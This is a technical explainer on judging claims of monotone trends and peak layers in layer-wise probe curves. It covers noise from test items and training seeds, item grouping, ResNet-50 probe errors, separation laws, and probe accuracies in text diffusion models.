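# Claims of monotone trends and peak layers in layer-wise probe and projection curves

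## What a layer-by-layer curve measures and why it is uneven

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each working on the numbers the previous one produced. A layer-wise curve plots one measurement, repeated at every layer, against depth. It has one point per layer, which means 12 points for a small language model, 48 for a medium-sized one, and more for the largest. Researchers use these curves to say where in a network some information becomes available, typically that it "grows with depth" or "peaks at layer 20". The curves are rarely smooth. They dip and recover, and whether the dips matter depends on how noisy the measurement was and how strong the claim is.

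### Activations, probes and projections

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through all its layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus twenty layers' additions. The entries of the vector at a given layer are that layer's activations. LLaMA-2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 5,120 of them per token at each layer. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vectors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which matters for the statistics below.

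A linear probe tests how well one layer's activations predict a label. The researcher runs texts with a known label, such as true or false, through the network and records the activation vector h at that layer. A linear classifier then learns a weight vector w and a constant b from some of the texts, and predicts "true" whenever w·h + b is above zero. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and each layer gets its own probe. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy, which is the share of the remaining texts it labels correctly. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

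A projection is the inner product v·h of the activation vector h with a direction v that the researcher takes to represent a concept, with no yes-or-no decision. Averaging it over texts, or taking the difference between the averages for true and false texts, again gives one number per layer. The direction often comes from a probe. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for fitting probes, uses the activations of a sentence's last token as a summary of the sentence, fits a probe to them, and rescales the probe's weight vector to length one to get the direction. Unlike accuracy, a projection has no upper limit and depends on the size of the activation vectors, which can grow with depth.

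The directions can also come from the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to score possible next words. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) multiply the residual stream at every layer by this matrix and check whether the right word outscores a wrong one. They warn that training fits the matrix to the last layer only. A low score at a middle layer may therefore come from a mismatch with the matrix rather than from missing information.

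### Noise from a finite set of test items

The source of unevenness with the simplest formula is the number of test items. If a probe's true accuracy is p and the researcher tests it on n independent items, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure for the benchmark scores of whole language models, and it applies to a single layer's probe just as well. With p = 0.775 and 1,000 items it is 0.013. With the 164 items of HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and an accuracy of one half, it is 0.04, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works out. (AUROC is not a plain average over items, so this formula does not fit it. The usual substitute is the bootstrap: redraw the items with replacement many times and see how much the result moves.)

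A claim about the shape of a curve concerns differences between layers, though, and the noise in a difference can be much smaller than the noise in either score. All layers face the same test items. An item that is hard at layer 14 is usually hard at layer 15 too, so a test set that happens to be difficult lowers both scores together and leaves the difference alone. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference for two models A and B as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r), where r is the correlation between their item-by-item scores. Put two layers in place of the two models, let their standard errors be equal, and it becomes

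s = SE × √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0 the layers share nothing and s is 1.41 times SE. At r = 0.8 it is 0.63 times SE.

Suppose a network has 32 layers and a probe's true accuracy rises evenly from 0.70 at the bottom to 0.85 at the top, in 31 steps of about 0.0048 each. With 1,000 test items and r = 0.8 between neighbouring layers, s is about 0.0083. The noise in a step is then nearly twice the size of the step, and if it is normally distributed, each measured step has a 0.28 probability of being negative. So about nine of the 31 measured steps go down, even though the true accuracy rises at every step.

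At these values, about 70 of the 1,000 items switch between right and wrong from one layer to the next. On average, about 37 become right and 33 become wrong, a difference small enough for chance to reverse easily. The largest single drop on such a curve is typically around 0.012. If r is the same for every pair of layers, the chance of seeing no drop is below one in ten thousand. If a reported curve for 1,000 items rises without a break across 32 layers, then it is much steeper than this one, its layers agree much more closely, or someone has smoothed the plot.

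With 10,000 items, s falls to 0.0026 and about one step reverses. The same arithmetic for other cases gives these expected numbers of reversals in 31 steps:

| Test items | r = 0 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1.0 | under 0.01 |

A flat curve would give 15.5 reversals. So with 100 items, it is hard to distinguish a real climb of fifteen points from no climb by counting reversals, even though the climb's two ends lie far apart. The correlation matters about as much as the number of items. Papers seldom report it, but anyone with the item-by-item results can compute it in one line of code.

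In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask how much data a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart, where a set-up is a task, a source of vectors (such as a particular layer of a particular model) and a type of classifier. They use McNemar's test, which ignores every item on which the two probes are both right or both wrong and compares the two kinds of disagreement, the 37 and the 33 above. They want a power of at least 0.8, meaning that the test detects a real difference at least four times in five. Reaching that power for one step of the example curve takes roughly 23,000 test items. Zhu and colleagues also advise that a gap of about half a percentage point in a pilot study may mean that there is no difference to find. Every step on the example curve is real but that small, so a researcher who tests the steps of a steadily rising curve one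 at a time can mistake all of them for no difference.

### Noise from training the probe

The formulas so far treat each probe as fixed, but a different training run would have given a different probe.

One limit on a probe's score is the number of labelled training texts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and tested them on 36,000 items, enough to make test noise small. Error (1 − AUROC) starts near 0.5 with few labels and falls towards a floor as labels are added. On judging whether statements are true, a probe on the smallest of seven related models, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor. On the largest, with 72 billion, it needed 240. This probe draws on all layers at once, so these numbers do not apply to single layers. But if some layers need more labels than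 others, a curve from 500 labels will differ in shape from one from 50,000, and part of the 500-label curve's rise with depth will come from later layers needing fewer labels.

A probe's score can also depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Lu and colleagues test whether a probe can tell who is to leave in "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and in "John promised Mary to leave" (John). They use leave-one-out cross-validation on 48 sentences, training on 47 and testing on the one left over, 48 times. For the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, a Google model, three seeds gave accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with the same layer, input positions and sentences. Those are 29, 23 and 30 correct out of 48, and the gap between the best and worst seed, 0.146, is about as large as the whole 32-layer rise in the example above. Lu and colleagues summarise the spread as a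 standard deviation of 0.064, "roughly three of 48 items", and call the probe ceilings stable. That is fair for most of their models (the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.625 all three times) but hard to accept for this one. The scores probably vary this much because the probe has far more weights than training sentences, and trains for a fixed 100 rounds with no penalty on large weights. Many different weight vectors then fit the 47 sentences about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training produces.

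Seeds can also matter very little. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports scores (here partial correlations) between 0.279 and 0.284 across twenty seeds at layer 11 of GPT-2, a small language model. In the same appendix, however, four seeds for a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, cluster near 0.185 and three near 0.251, so the reported mean of 0.214 falls between the two clusters. The paper also points out that the narrow interval for GPT-2 reflects only variation between seeds, because all twenty probes used the same activations and texts. If twenty seeds all showed a dip at layer 17, a quirk in the test set could still be the cause.

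When developers train many probes and keep the best, the choice of seed is itself a source of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training probes with 100 seeds and selecting one by validation loss. Its error bars for probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds. The language models it compares them with run once without randomness, so their error bars reflect only the finite test set.

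The researcher chooses the penalty on large weights, or regularisation, and this choice shifts the whole curve. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with one tuned on validation data separately at every layer, for six models and six datasets. Tuning raised the accuracy averaged over layers by 3.5 percentage points. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this average rose from 66.3% to 74.0% on a dataset of hateful posts, but by only 0.1 points on statements about cities. The gain also differs between layers. For sarcasm detection with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 3.8 points on the layer average but only 2.0 at the best layer, so the curve was more sharply peaked with the fixed penalty than with the tuned one. The penalty also affects projections, because the fitted direction depends on it. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data and refitted,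 the resulting directions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

### Items that come in groups

The standard error assumes independent items, but items in probing datasets are often related. Ten statements may share a country, six questions may share a passage, or one person may have supplied forty recordings. Items from one group tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 of them give much less information than 1,000 independent items. Miller measured the effect on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when grouping was ignored and 1.34 when it was taken into account. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. If grouping tripled s in the example curve, the expected number of reversals would rise from nine to about thirteen.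 Lu and colleagues used 48 sentences, made up of 16 sets of translations. They resampled whole sets in their bootstrap and got 95% intervals between 0.23 and 0.42 wide.

Grouping can also shift the level of a curve when members of one group land on both sides of the split between training and test data. The German sentences in which the first-named person leaves all use the same verb, *versprach* (promised), so a probe can score well by learning the verb. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the test, holding out each verb in turn. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at layer 17, the score of a probe on the verb's activations fell from 1.000 to 0.889 on these promise-type sentences in the three languages, still far above chance. Probes on three smaller models had scored above 0.90 at their best layers and lost at least 0.30. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), on how models represent whether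 an answer is correct, avoids this problem by keeping all items that belong to one question on the same side of every split.

Shared content can also make a probe do worse than guessing. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an AI Alignment Forum post about probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, reports some accuracies well below 50%. A reader asked how that could happen, since a probe that has learned nothing should at worst predict the more common label. Test noise isn't enough to explain it, because holding out a fifth of two sets of 1,500 statements about cities gives 600 test items and a standard error of 0.02.

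The post's author explains the very low scores with an example. If the full dataset has five true and five false statements about India, a random split might put four of the true ones and two of the false ones into the training data. The probe then learns to associate "India" with "true", but the test data has one true statement and three false ones, so the association misleads it. Because the full dataset is balanced, any accidental pattern in the training data must be reversed in the test data. The author reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs of a different kind, mainly to check that the very low scores do not occur with more data.

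*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) isolates the same mechanism. Holding out an item slightly lowers the share of its label in the training data, so a classifier that leans towards the average training label leans away from the right answer every time. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Removing one training item with the opposite label to the held-out item in each round brought it back to 0.5.

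Lu and colleagues use leave-one-out on a set with 24 sentences of each type, so the bias may have lowered their weakest scores. Gemma's 0.479 can be explained without it, since that score is one item short of half, which is within the standard error of 0.07 for 48 items. In layer-wise curves, the bias matters mostly at layers where the concept is hard to predict, because the probe falls back on the average label there. Leave-one-out can therefore push the early part of a curve down and make the later rise look steeper than it is.

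### Real differences between layers

Some unevenness comes from the network itself. A concept can become harder to separate in a later layer, because any addition to the residual stream can blur a distinction that was clear before. A dip may be real if it persists with new test items, new training texts and new seeds, and is large compared with s.

Agreement among a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a dip were due to chance, with even odds of going either way, all three seeds would show it one time in eight. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) makes this point about an ordering that held in all three of its seeds, because the smallest p-value a one-sided sign test can give with three seeds is 0.125. A repeated-measures analysis of variance addresses a separate and easier question, whether the layers differ at all. It tests all layers together but gives no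 information about their order. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that with two systems this analysis reduces to the ordinary paired test.

### From "higher at the end" to "peaks at layer 20"

Papers describe layer-wise curves in a few ways, which require very different evidence. Each description can refer to the reported numbers or to the true curve behind them. If one layer's measured accuracy is lower than the previous layer's, "accuracy increases at every layer" is false of the reported numbers, but it could still be true of the network if noise could have produced the drop. The table below treats each description as a claim about the true curve.

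| Claim | Meaning for the true curve | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The end is higher than the start | The last layer scores above the first | A paired difference between last and first layer that is clearly zero or negative |
| The trend is upward on the whole | Later layers tend to score higher than earlier ones | An overall slope that is clearly zero or negative |
| Monotone within a tolerance | No later layer is below an earlier one by more than a stated amount | One drop that exceeds the stated amount by more than noise can explain |
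| Monotone | No later layer is below an earlier one at all | One drop between any two layers that noise cannot explain |
| Strictly monotone | Every step goes up | Such a drop, or a stretch where the curve is level |
| A single peak | The curve rises to one top and falls after it | A valley: a layer that is clearly lower than some layer on each side of it |
| A peak at a named layer | That layer has the highest true score | Any other layer that clearly scores higher |

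The order from weak to strong is only approximate. For example, a curve can rise for thirty layers and then fall below its starting value at the last one, and its trend is still upward. A flat curve counts as monotone, so an author who writes "monotone" nearly always means "monotone, and higher at the end". The two claims about peaks have their own order from weak to strong, because a curve that falls after its peak is not monotone.

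On the example curve with 1,000 items, accuracy at the last layer exceeds accuracy at the first by eight standard errors, even if the two layers share no noise. The claim that accuracy is higher at the end is therefore safe despite the nine reversals. Those reversals do not refute monotonicity either. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% over all 31 steps, a researcher should call a drop between neighbouring layers real only if it is at least about 0.025, twice the largest drop that noise usually produces here. This does not show that the curve is monotone, since a true dip of 0.01 would go unnoticed in these data. No finite experiment can establish strict monotonicity, because a step can always be too small to detect. An experiment can, however, support monotonicity within a tolerance. If the data rule out every drop larger than 0.03, a paper can report that, and readers can judge whether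 0.03 is small enough for their purpose.

Claims about a named peak are the most fragile, because neighbouring layers at the top of a curve often differ by less than s, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate that layer's true score. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, GPT-2's curve peaks at layer 11 with a score of 0.282 in the twenty-seed protocol, and at layer 8 with 0.288 in the seven-seed protocol. The paper reports that the top three layers are within 0.015 of each other. Each peak is correct for its own run, but neither establishes which layer of GPT-2 is best.

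## ResNet-50: the first claim that separability grows monotonically

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They applied it to the layers of trained image classifiers and concluded that linear separability, or how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, increases monotonically with depth. They printed the error at every layer for one network, so readers can check the claim against the numbers.

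ResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each layer, it represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers with one number per region of the image. Like the blocks of a transformer, most of its 16 blocks add to their input, turning x into x + r(x), where r is the function the block has learned. Alain and Bengio attached a probe to the input image and one after each of the 16 additions.

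A grid of 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 channels holds about 200,000 numbers, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need 200 million weights to use them all. Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each channel over its positions, leaving one number per channel. The table gives the share of validation images that each probe got wrong.

| Position | Channels | Error, in order of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
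| add_1 to add_3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| add_4 to add_7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| add_8 to add_13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| add_14 to add_16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.999. The error falls at 15 of the 16 steps and rises by 0.01 at the other, from add_7 to add_8. Of the 136 possible pairs of positions, this is the only one in which the later position has the higher error.

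Pooling leaves the deeper probes with more inputs, which could explain part of the improvement but not most of it, since 0.53 of the 0.68 drop in error happens between blocks with the same number of channels. Pooling does put the early layers at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 itself pools its last block before classifying, so the last probe loses nothing, but an early probe loses any useful information about where an edge or a colour appears. Without pooling, the curve would probably start at a lower error and fall less steeply.

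### How the paper words the finding

Alain and Bengio call the relationship between depth and error "almost perfectly monotonic" next to these numbers and keep the "almost" in their discussion, but they drop it in the abstract and the conclusion. Only the weaker wording is correct, because one of the sixteen steps in the table goes against the trend. The overstatement is small, but many readers know a paper only from its abstract.

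The paper's results for other networks are harder to check. For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, out of about 4,000 at some positions and 426,320 at others. They admit that there was no simple fair choice. They show the errors of the 17 probes as colours running from red to green and blue, so a rise of 0.01 would be invisible.

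They also probed a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The probes' test error improves at every position except for "a minor kink" at fc1_preact, the output of a fully connected layer before its activation function. Each number in this output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers plus a constant. A linear probe on such sums is itself a weighted sum of the earlier numbers, so an ideal probe one position earlier could do everything this one does. A purely linear step can therefore preserve or reduce separability, but can't raise it. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for two sets of points. There was therefore no reason to expect an improvement at fc1_preact. If the test error does improve at a linear step, the reason lies in the training of the probe, which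 may, for example, have fewer weights to overfit with.

### Testing the one reversal

Whether the rise at add_8 is more than noise depends on the number of validation images, which Alain and Bengio do not state. They probably computed the ResNet-50 errors on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Researchers often test on the full set because the labels of the official test images are not public, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) explains, and most experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did the same.

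With 50,000 images, an error of 0.765 has a standard error of 0.0019. If the two probes' mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their errors would have a standard error of √2 × 0.0019 = 0.0027. A rise of 0.01 is 3.7 times that, which is too large to attribute to chance, even though we picked it out as the only reversal among 16 steps. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.019, and the rise could easily be noise.

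Rounding also makes the size of the rise uncertain, and a larger test set would not remove that uncertainty. An error printed as 0.76 lies between 0.755 and 0.765, and one printed as 0.77 lies between 0.765 and 0.775, so the rise before rounding was anywhere from just above 0 to just under 0.02. If all values in those ranges are equally likely, the probability that the rise exceeds 0.0053, the usual 5% threshold for 50,000 images, is 0.86. Two more decimals would have shown whether it does. Rounding cannot have hidden a reversal elsewhere in the table, because it never swaps the order of two numbers and no two neighbouring entries are equal.

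Both probes classify the same images, so the paired comparison is the better one. McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues used to compare probing set-ups, needs two counts: b, the number of images that the add_7 probe gets right and the add_8 probe gets wrong, and c, the number for which it is the other way round. The rise in error is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of images. If the two probes were equally good, each of the b + c images would be as likely to land in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin, and

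z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

would roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Values beyond ±1.96 then occur 5% of the time.

A rise of 0.01 on 50,000 images means b − c = 500. z also depends on b + c, which the printed errors do not determine. If exactly one of the two probes is right on 10% of the images, then b = 2,750, c = 2,250 and z is 7.1. If the probes' mistakes are unrelated, that share is about 36% and z falls to 3.7, the same as in the unpaired comparison. With 1,000 images and a share of 10%, b would be 55, c would be 45 and z would be 1. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

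A significant result would show that the add_8 probe is worse than the add_7 probe on new images, but not quite that the layer is worse. Training a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it has no false minima, but a run that stops early still misses the best solution. Alain and Bengio advise researchers who find the measurements useful not to worry too much about how close their probes come to that solution. This advice is sound for a drop of 0.68 but not for a rise of 0.01. The add_8 probe has 1,025,000 parameters, compared with 513,000 for add_7, so it may need longer training and can overfit more.

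The network's design offers another explanation, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it. At add_8 the grid shrinks from 28 × 28 positions to 14 × 14 and the number of channels doubles. The sum x + r(x) needs two terms of the same shape, so this block cannot pass x on unchanged as most blocks do. It first has to convert x to the new shape, which can lose detail. But Alain and Bengio identify three places where the image shrinks and the channels increase, and at the other two the error falls, by 0.01 at add_4 and by 0.10 at add_14, the largest fall in the table. A single reversal placed at random among 16 steps would also hit one of the three with a probability of 3/16.

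The table does support monotonicity within a tolerance, because no block's error on the validation images used is 0.02 or more above that of an earlier block.

### Why separability can rise when information cannot

A network cannot add information about an image as it processes it. The data processing inequality makes this precise. If Z depends on X only through Y, written X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

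where the mutual information I measures, in bits, how much one variable tells us about another. Each block of ResNet-50 computes its output from the previous block's output alone. It follows that add_16 carries no more information about the image, or about its class, than add_1 does. Yet the error of the probe falls from 0.94 to 0.31.

The two facts are compatible because a linear probe detects only the information that a linear classifier can use. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the class is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. No straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four points right. If the next layer keeps x₁ and x₂ and adds their product, x₁x₂, it adds no information, because the product can be computed from the other two numbers. But x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when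 they agree, so a linear probe on all three numbers can classify every point correctly.

Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains all the information in the picture, but a person could notice the lion in time to run only by seeing the picture.

The inequality therefore gives no reason to expect a rise in separability, and it doesn't rule out a dip. Training doesn't require a rise at every layer either, because the loss applies directly only to the last layer. Alain and Bengio describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. To show that probes can diagnose failures, they built a 128-layer network for MNIST, deliberately too deep, with an extra connection that bypassed the first half. The connection made the network trainable, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half. Separability there must have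 dropped well below that of the raw image before recovering where the connection rejoined. Monotone growth is therefore an empirical observation about ordinary, successfully trained classifiers, and it needs checking in each new one.

### Training each layer to be separable

Later work on supervised classifiers mostly agrees that separability increases overall with depth. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, probe accuracy on 300 ImageNet classes peaks at the end of the network. This doesn't establish a monotonic rise, because accuracy could still dip at earlier layers.

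Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, made separability the goal of training. They built a network one layer at a time. In the simplest version, they froze the layers already trained, added a new layer with a linear classifier on top, and trained these two together.

Under certain conditions, this method guarantees monotone improvement in the loss on the training images. The new layer can copy its input, which has already passed through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so applying a second ReLU changes nothing. With the previous classifier on top, the training loss would then be the same as it was one layer earlier, and it cannot rise as long as training ends no worse than this starting point. The guarantee does not cover the error on new images. It also assumes that the layer does not shrink the grid, but the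 grid does shrink at add_8 in ResNet-50.

In practice, accuracy on new images rose too. On ImageNet, an eight-layer network went from about 23% to about 80%, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five guesses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Belilovsky and colleagues report that linear separability increases monotonically over five layers. Their curve averages 15 runs, covering three network widths and five seeds. Averaging reduces the standard deviation between seeds from about 0.58 percentage points to about 0.15, so small reversals in single networks could disappear from the plot, but Belilovsky and colleagues say the individual curves closely resemble the average.

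They also tried replacing the linear classifier with classifiers that had one or two hidden layers. Linear separability then rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Maximizing the gain at every layer therefore did not produce the most separable final layer.

### A geometric law for classifiers

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, go beyond monotonicity and claim that every layer improves separation by the same factor. They measure separation without a probe. At each layer, let SS_w be the covariance matrix of the data points around their own class averages, and SS_b the covariance matrix of the class averages around the overall average. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is

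D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that SS_b usually lacks. D is small when the classes form tight clusters that lie far apart. The proposed law is

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0, with 0 < ρ < 1,

where l is the layer and D_0 belongs to the raw input. Equivalently, log D falls by the same amount at every layer.

The main evidence comes from nine fully connected networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, which He and Su trained in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The correlation between log D and the layer number lies between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, D is multiplied by about ρ = 0.818 at each layer, so it halves about every three and a half layers and ends up about 45 times smaller than it began.

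He and Su tested the law under favourable conditions. They measured D on the training images, by default 1,000 images of 10 × 10 pixels, and trained the networks until they fitted these images almost perfectly. For each training method they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the one for which the law held best. On test images they found only a "fuzzy version" of the law. The law does not hold early in training, when D may even grow with depth. It is often unclear in networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations within the network, and it is weaker in ResNet18 than in shallower residual networks. It does not hold at all in the language model BERT. In residual networks the law appears when one counts blocks instead of single layers, and Alain and Bengio also placed their probes at blocks.

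A later paper, *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, treats equal progress as one of several possibilities. Depending on the amounts of noise and nonlinearity, all layers improve the features equally, the shallow layers improve them more, or the deep layers do.

### Does a close fit imply monotonicity?

A correlation of −0.997 rules out reversals over eight layers but not over forty. The correlation depends on how large the deviations from a straight line are relative to the whole fall from the first layer to the last, whereas a reversal only requires the deviations to outweigh the fall from one layer to the next. With more layers, each step is a smaller share of the whole fall, so smaller deviations can cause a reversal.

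Suppose that log D falls by β per layer, with independent, normally distributed deviations of standard deviation σ. For L measured layers and a correlation r,

σ/β = √((L² − 1)/12 × (1 − r²)/r²).

A step goes the wrong way with probability Φ(−β/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by the L − 1 steps gives the expected number of reversals:

| Correlation | 8 layers | 20 layers | 40 layers |
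|---|---|---|---|
| −0.999 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| −0.997 | under 0.01 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| −0.98 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

One reversal would therefore not be surprising in the 20-layer network with a correlation of −0.997, but He and Su's 8-layer networks very probably have none.

The table misleads when the deviations are not independent. The ResNet-50 errors have a correlation of −0.98 with the layer number. For 17 points with that correlation and independent deviations, we would expect nearly four reversals. There is only one, because much of the deviation is a smooth bend, with the error falling slowly at first and faster later. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish a smooth bend from repeated reversals, so it cannot establish or refute monotonicity.

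To find out whether every layer improves class separation, researchers have to test each one. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) describes tests that compare how well the classes are separated in a layer's input and in its output.

The difference between a good fit and monotonicity matters more for language models, which tend to have more layers. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, number the tokens in a model's vocabulary and fit a linear regression that predicts the next token's number from the activations at each layer. The prediction residual PR is the share of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. They find

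PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR_1,

with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997 in a range of openly available models. For GPT-1, which has 12 layers, ρ is about 0.993. Each layer then reduces the unexplained share by only 0.7%, and the whole network reduces it by about 7%. Llama 2 13B, another of their models, has 40 layers, and for that many the table allows eight reversals even at −0.997.

The measure also depends on the token numbering and the choice of text. A token's number reflects how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, built its vocabulary. When He and Su shuffled the numbers, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer very clear. The same happened with text from the RedPajama collection. For each model, they normally used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. BERT follows the law only noisily, and only on its own training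 task of filling in masked words. T5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, does not follow it even on its own task.

He and Su also had the regression predict the current token or the previous one, and the unexplained share then rose with depth. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and ResNet-50 is trained to classify photographs. In both, prediction improved with depth for the output the network was trained to produce. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own classes, so their result gives no reason to expect that a probe for some other property, such as the lion's position in the picture, would also improve with depth.

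## Text diffusion models: a reported monotonic rise with drops in the table

A text diffusion model starts with masked (hidden) tokens and fills in all positions in parallel over many steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) study how to steer four text diffusion models towards a chosen topic, sentiment or style. In an appendix they report how well linear probes at different layers tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They sum up the result as "Monotonic rise then plateau" and add that accuracy increases with depth in all four models.

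| Model | Layers | Probe accuracy in %, with the layer in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 12 | 80.9 (0), 82.2 (4), 82.7 (5), 83.1 (6), 84.0 (7), 84.7 (8), 84.4 (9), 84.0 (10), 84.4 (11) |
| SEDD | 12 | 81.5 (0), 77.8 (4), 78.6 (5), 79.9 (6), 81.3 (7), 82.1 (8), 81.8 (9), 82.4 (10), 83.2 (11) |
| Dream | 28 | 88.5 (0), 90.7 (4), 95.0 (8), 97.6 (13), 98.2 (17), 98.0 (20), 98.0 (23), 98.0 (27) |
| LLaDA | 32 | 86.4 (0), 88.1 (4), 91.4 (8), 95.5 (14), 97.3 (20), 98.1 (23), 98.0 (26), 97.9 (31) |

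MDLM and SEDD have 124 million parameters each and share an architecture and training text, but they use different loss functions. Dream (7 billion parameters) began as Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, while LLaDA (8 billion) was trained with diffusion from the start.

The summary doesn't fit SEDD. Its accuracy falls by 3.7 points between layers 0 and 4, and it has no plateau because its highest score comes at the last layer. Zhou and colleagues say in their next bullet point that SEDD dips before rising. In the other three models, the only drops come after the peak, and the largest is 0.7 points.

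Counting reversals would miss this difference, because SEDD and MDLM each have two among their eight printed steps and LLaDA has two among seven. A useful measure has to account for the size of the drops. One such measure is the distance between the curve and the nearest monotone curve.

### Finding the nearest monotone curve

Isotonic regression finds that curve. Given scores y₁, …, y_k in order of depth, it chooses fitted values x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_k that minimise

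D = (y₁ − x₁)² + … + (y_k − x_k)².

Several statisticians discovered the method independently in the 1950s, as de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009) recount in *Isotone Optimization in R*. The usual way to compute the fit is to pool adjacent violators. Each score starts as its own block. Whenever a block is lower than the one before it, the two merge and take the average of their scores. This repeats until no such pair remains.

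SEDD's curve is short enough to fit by hand. The first two scores fall from 81.5 to 77.8, so they merge into a block with an average of 79.65. The next score, 78.6, is below that average, so it joins the block and lowers the average to 79.3. The next two scores, 79.9 and 81.3, rise and stay unchanged. The scores then fall from 82.1 to 81.8, so those two merge at 81.95. The last two scores stay unchanged.

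| Layer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Monotone fit | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 81.95 | 81.95 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Squared gap | 4.84 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to D = 7.6. For MDLM, the scores at layers 8 to 10 pool to 84.37, the last score is just above that, and D is 0.25. D is 0.03 for Dream and 0.02 for LLaDA.

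These distances are not directly comparable across models, because an accuracy near 98% has about a seventh of the variance of one near 84% with the same number of test items. Relative to the noise, Dream's 0.03 is about as large as MDLM's 0.25. SEDD's distance is far larger than either, with or without adjusting for noise.

### How many reviews are behind each score

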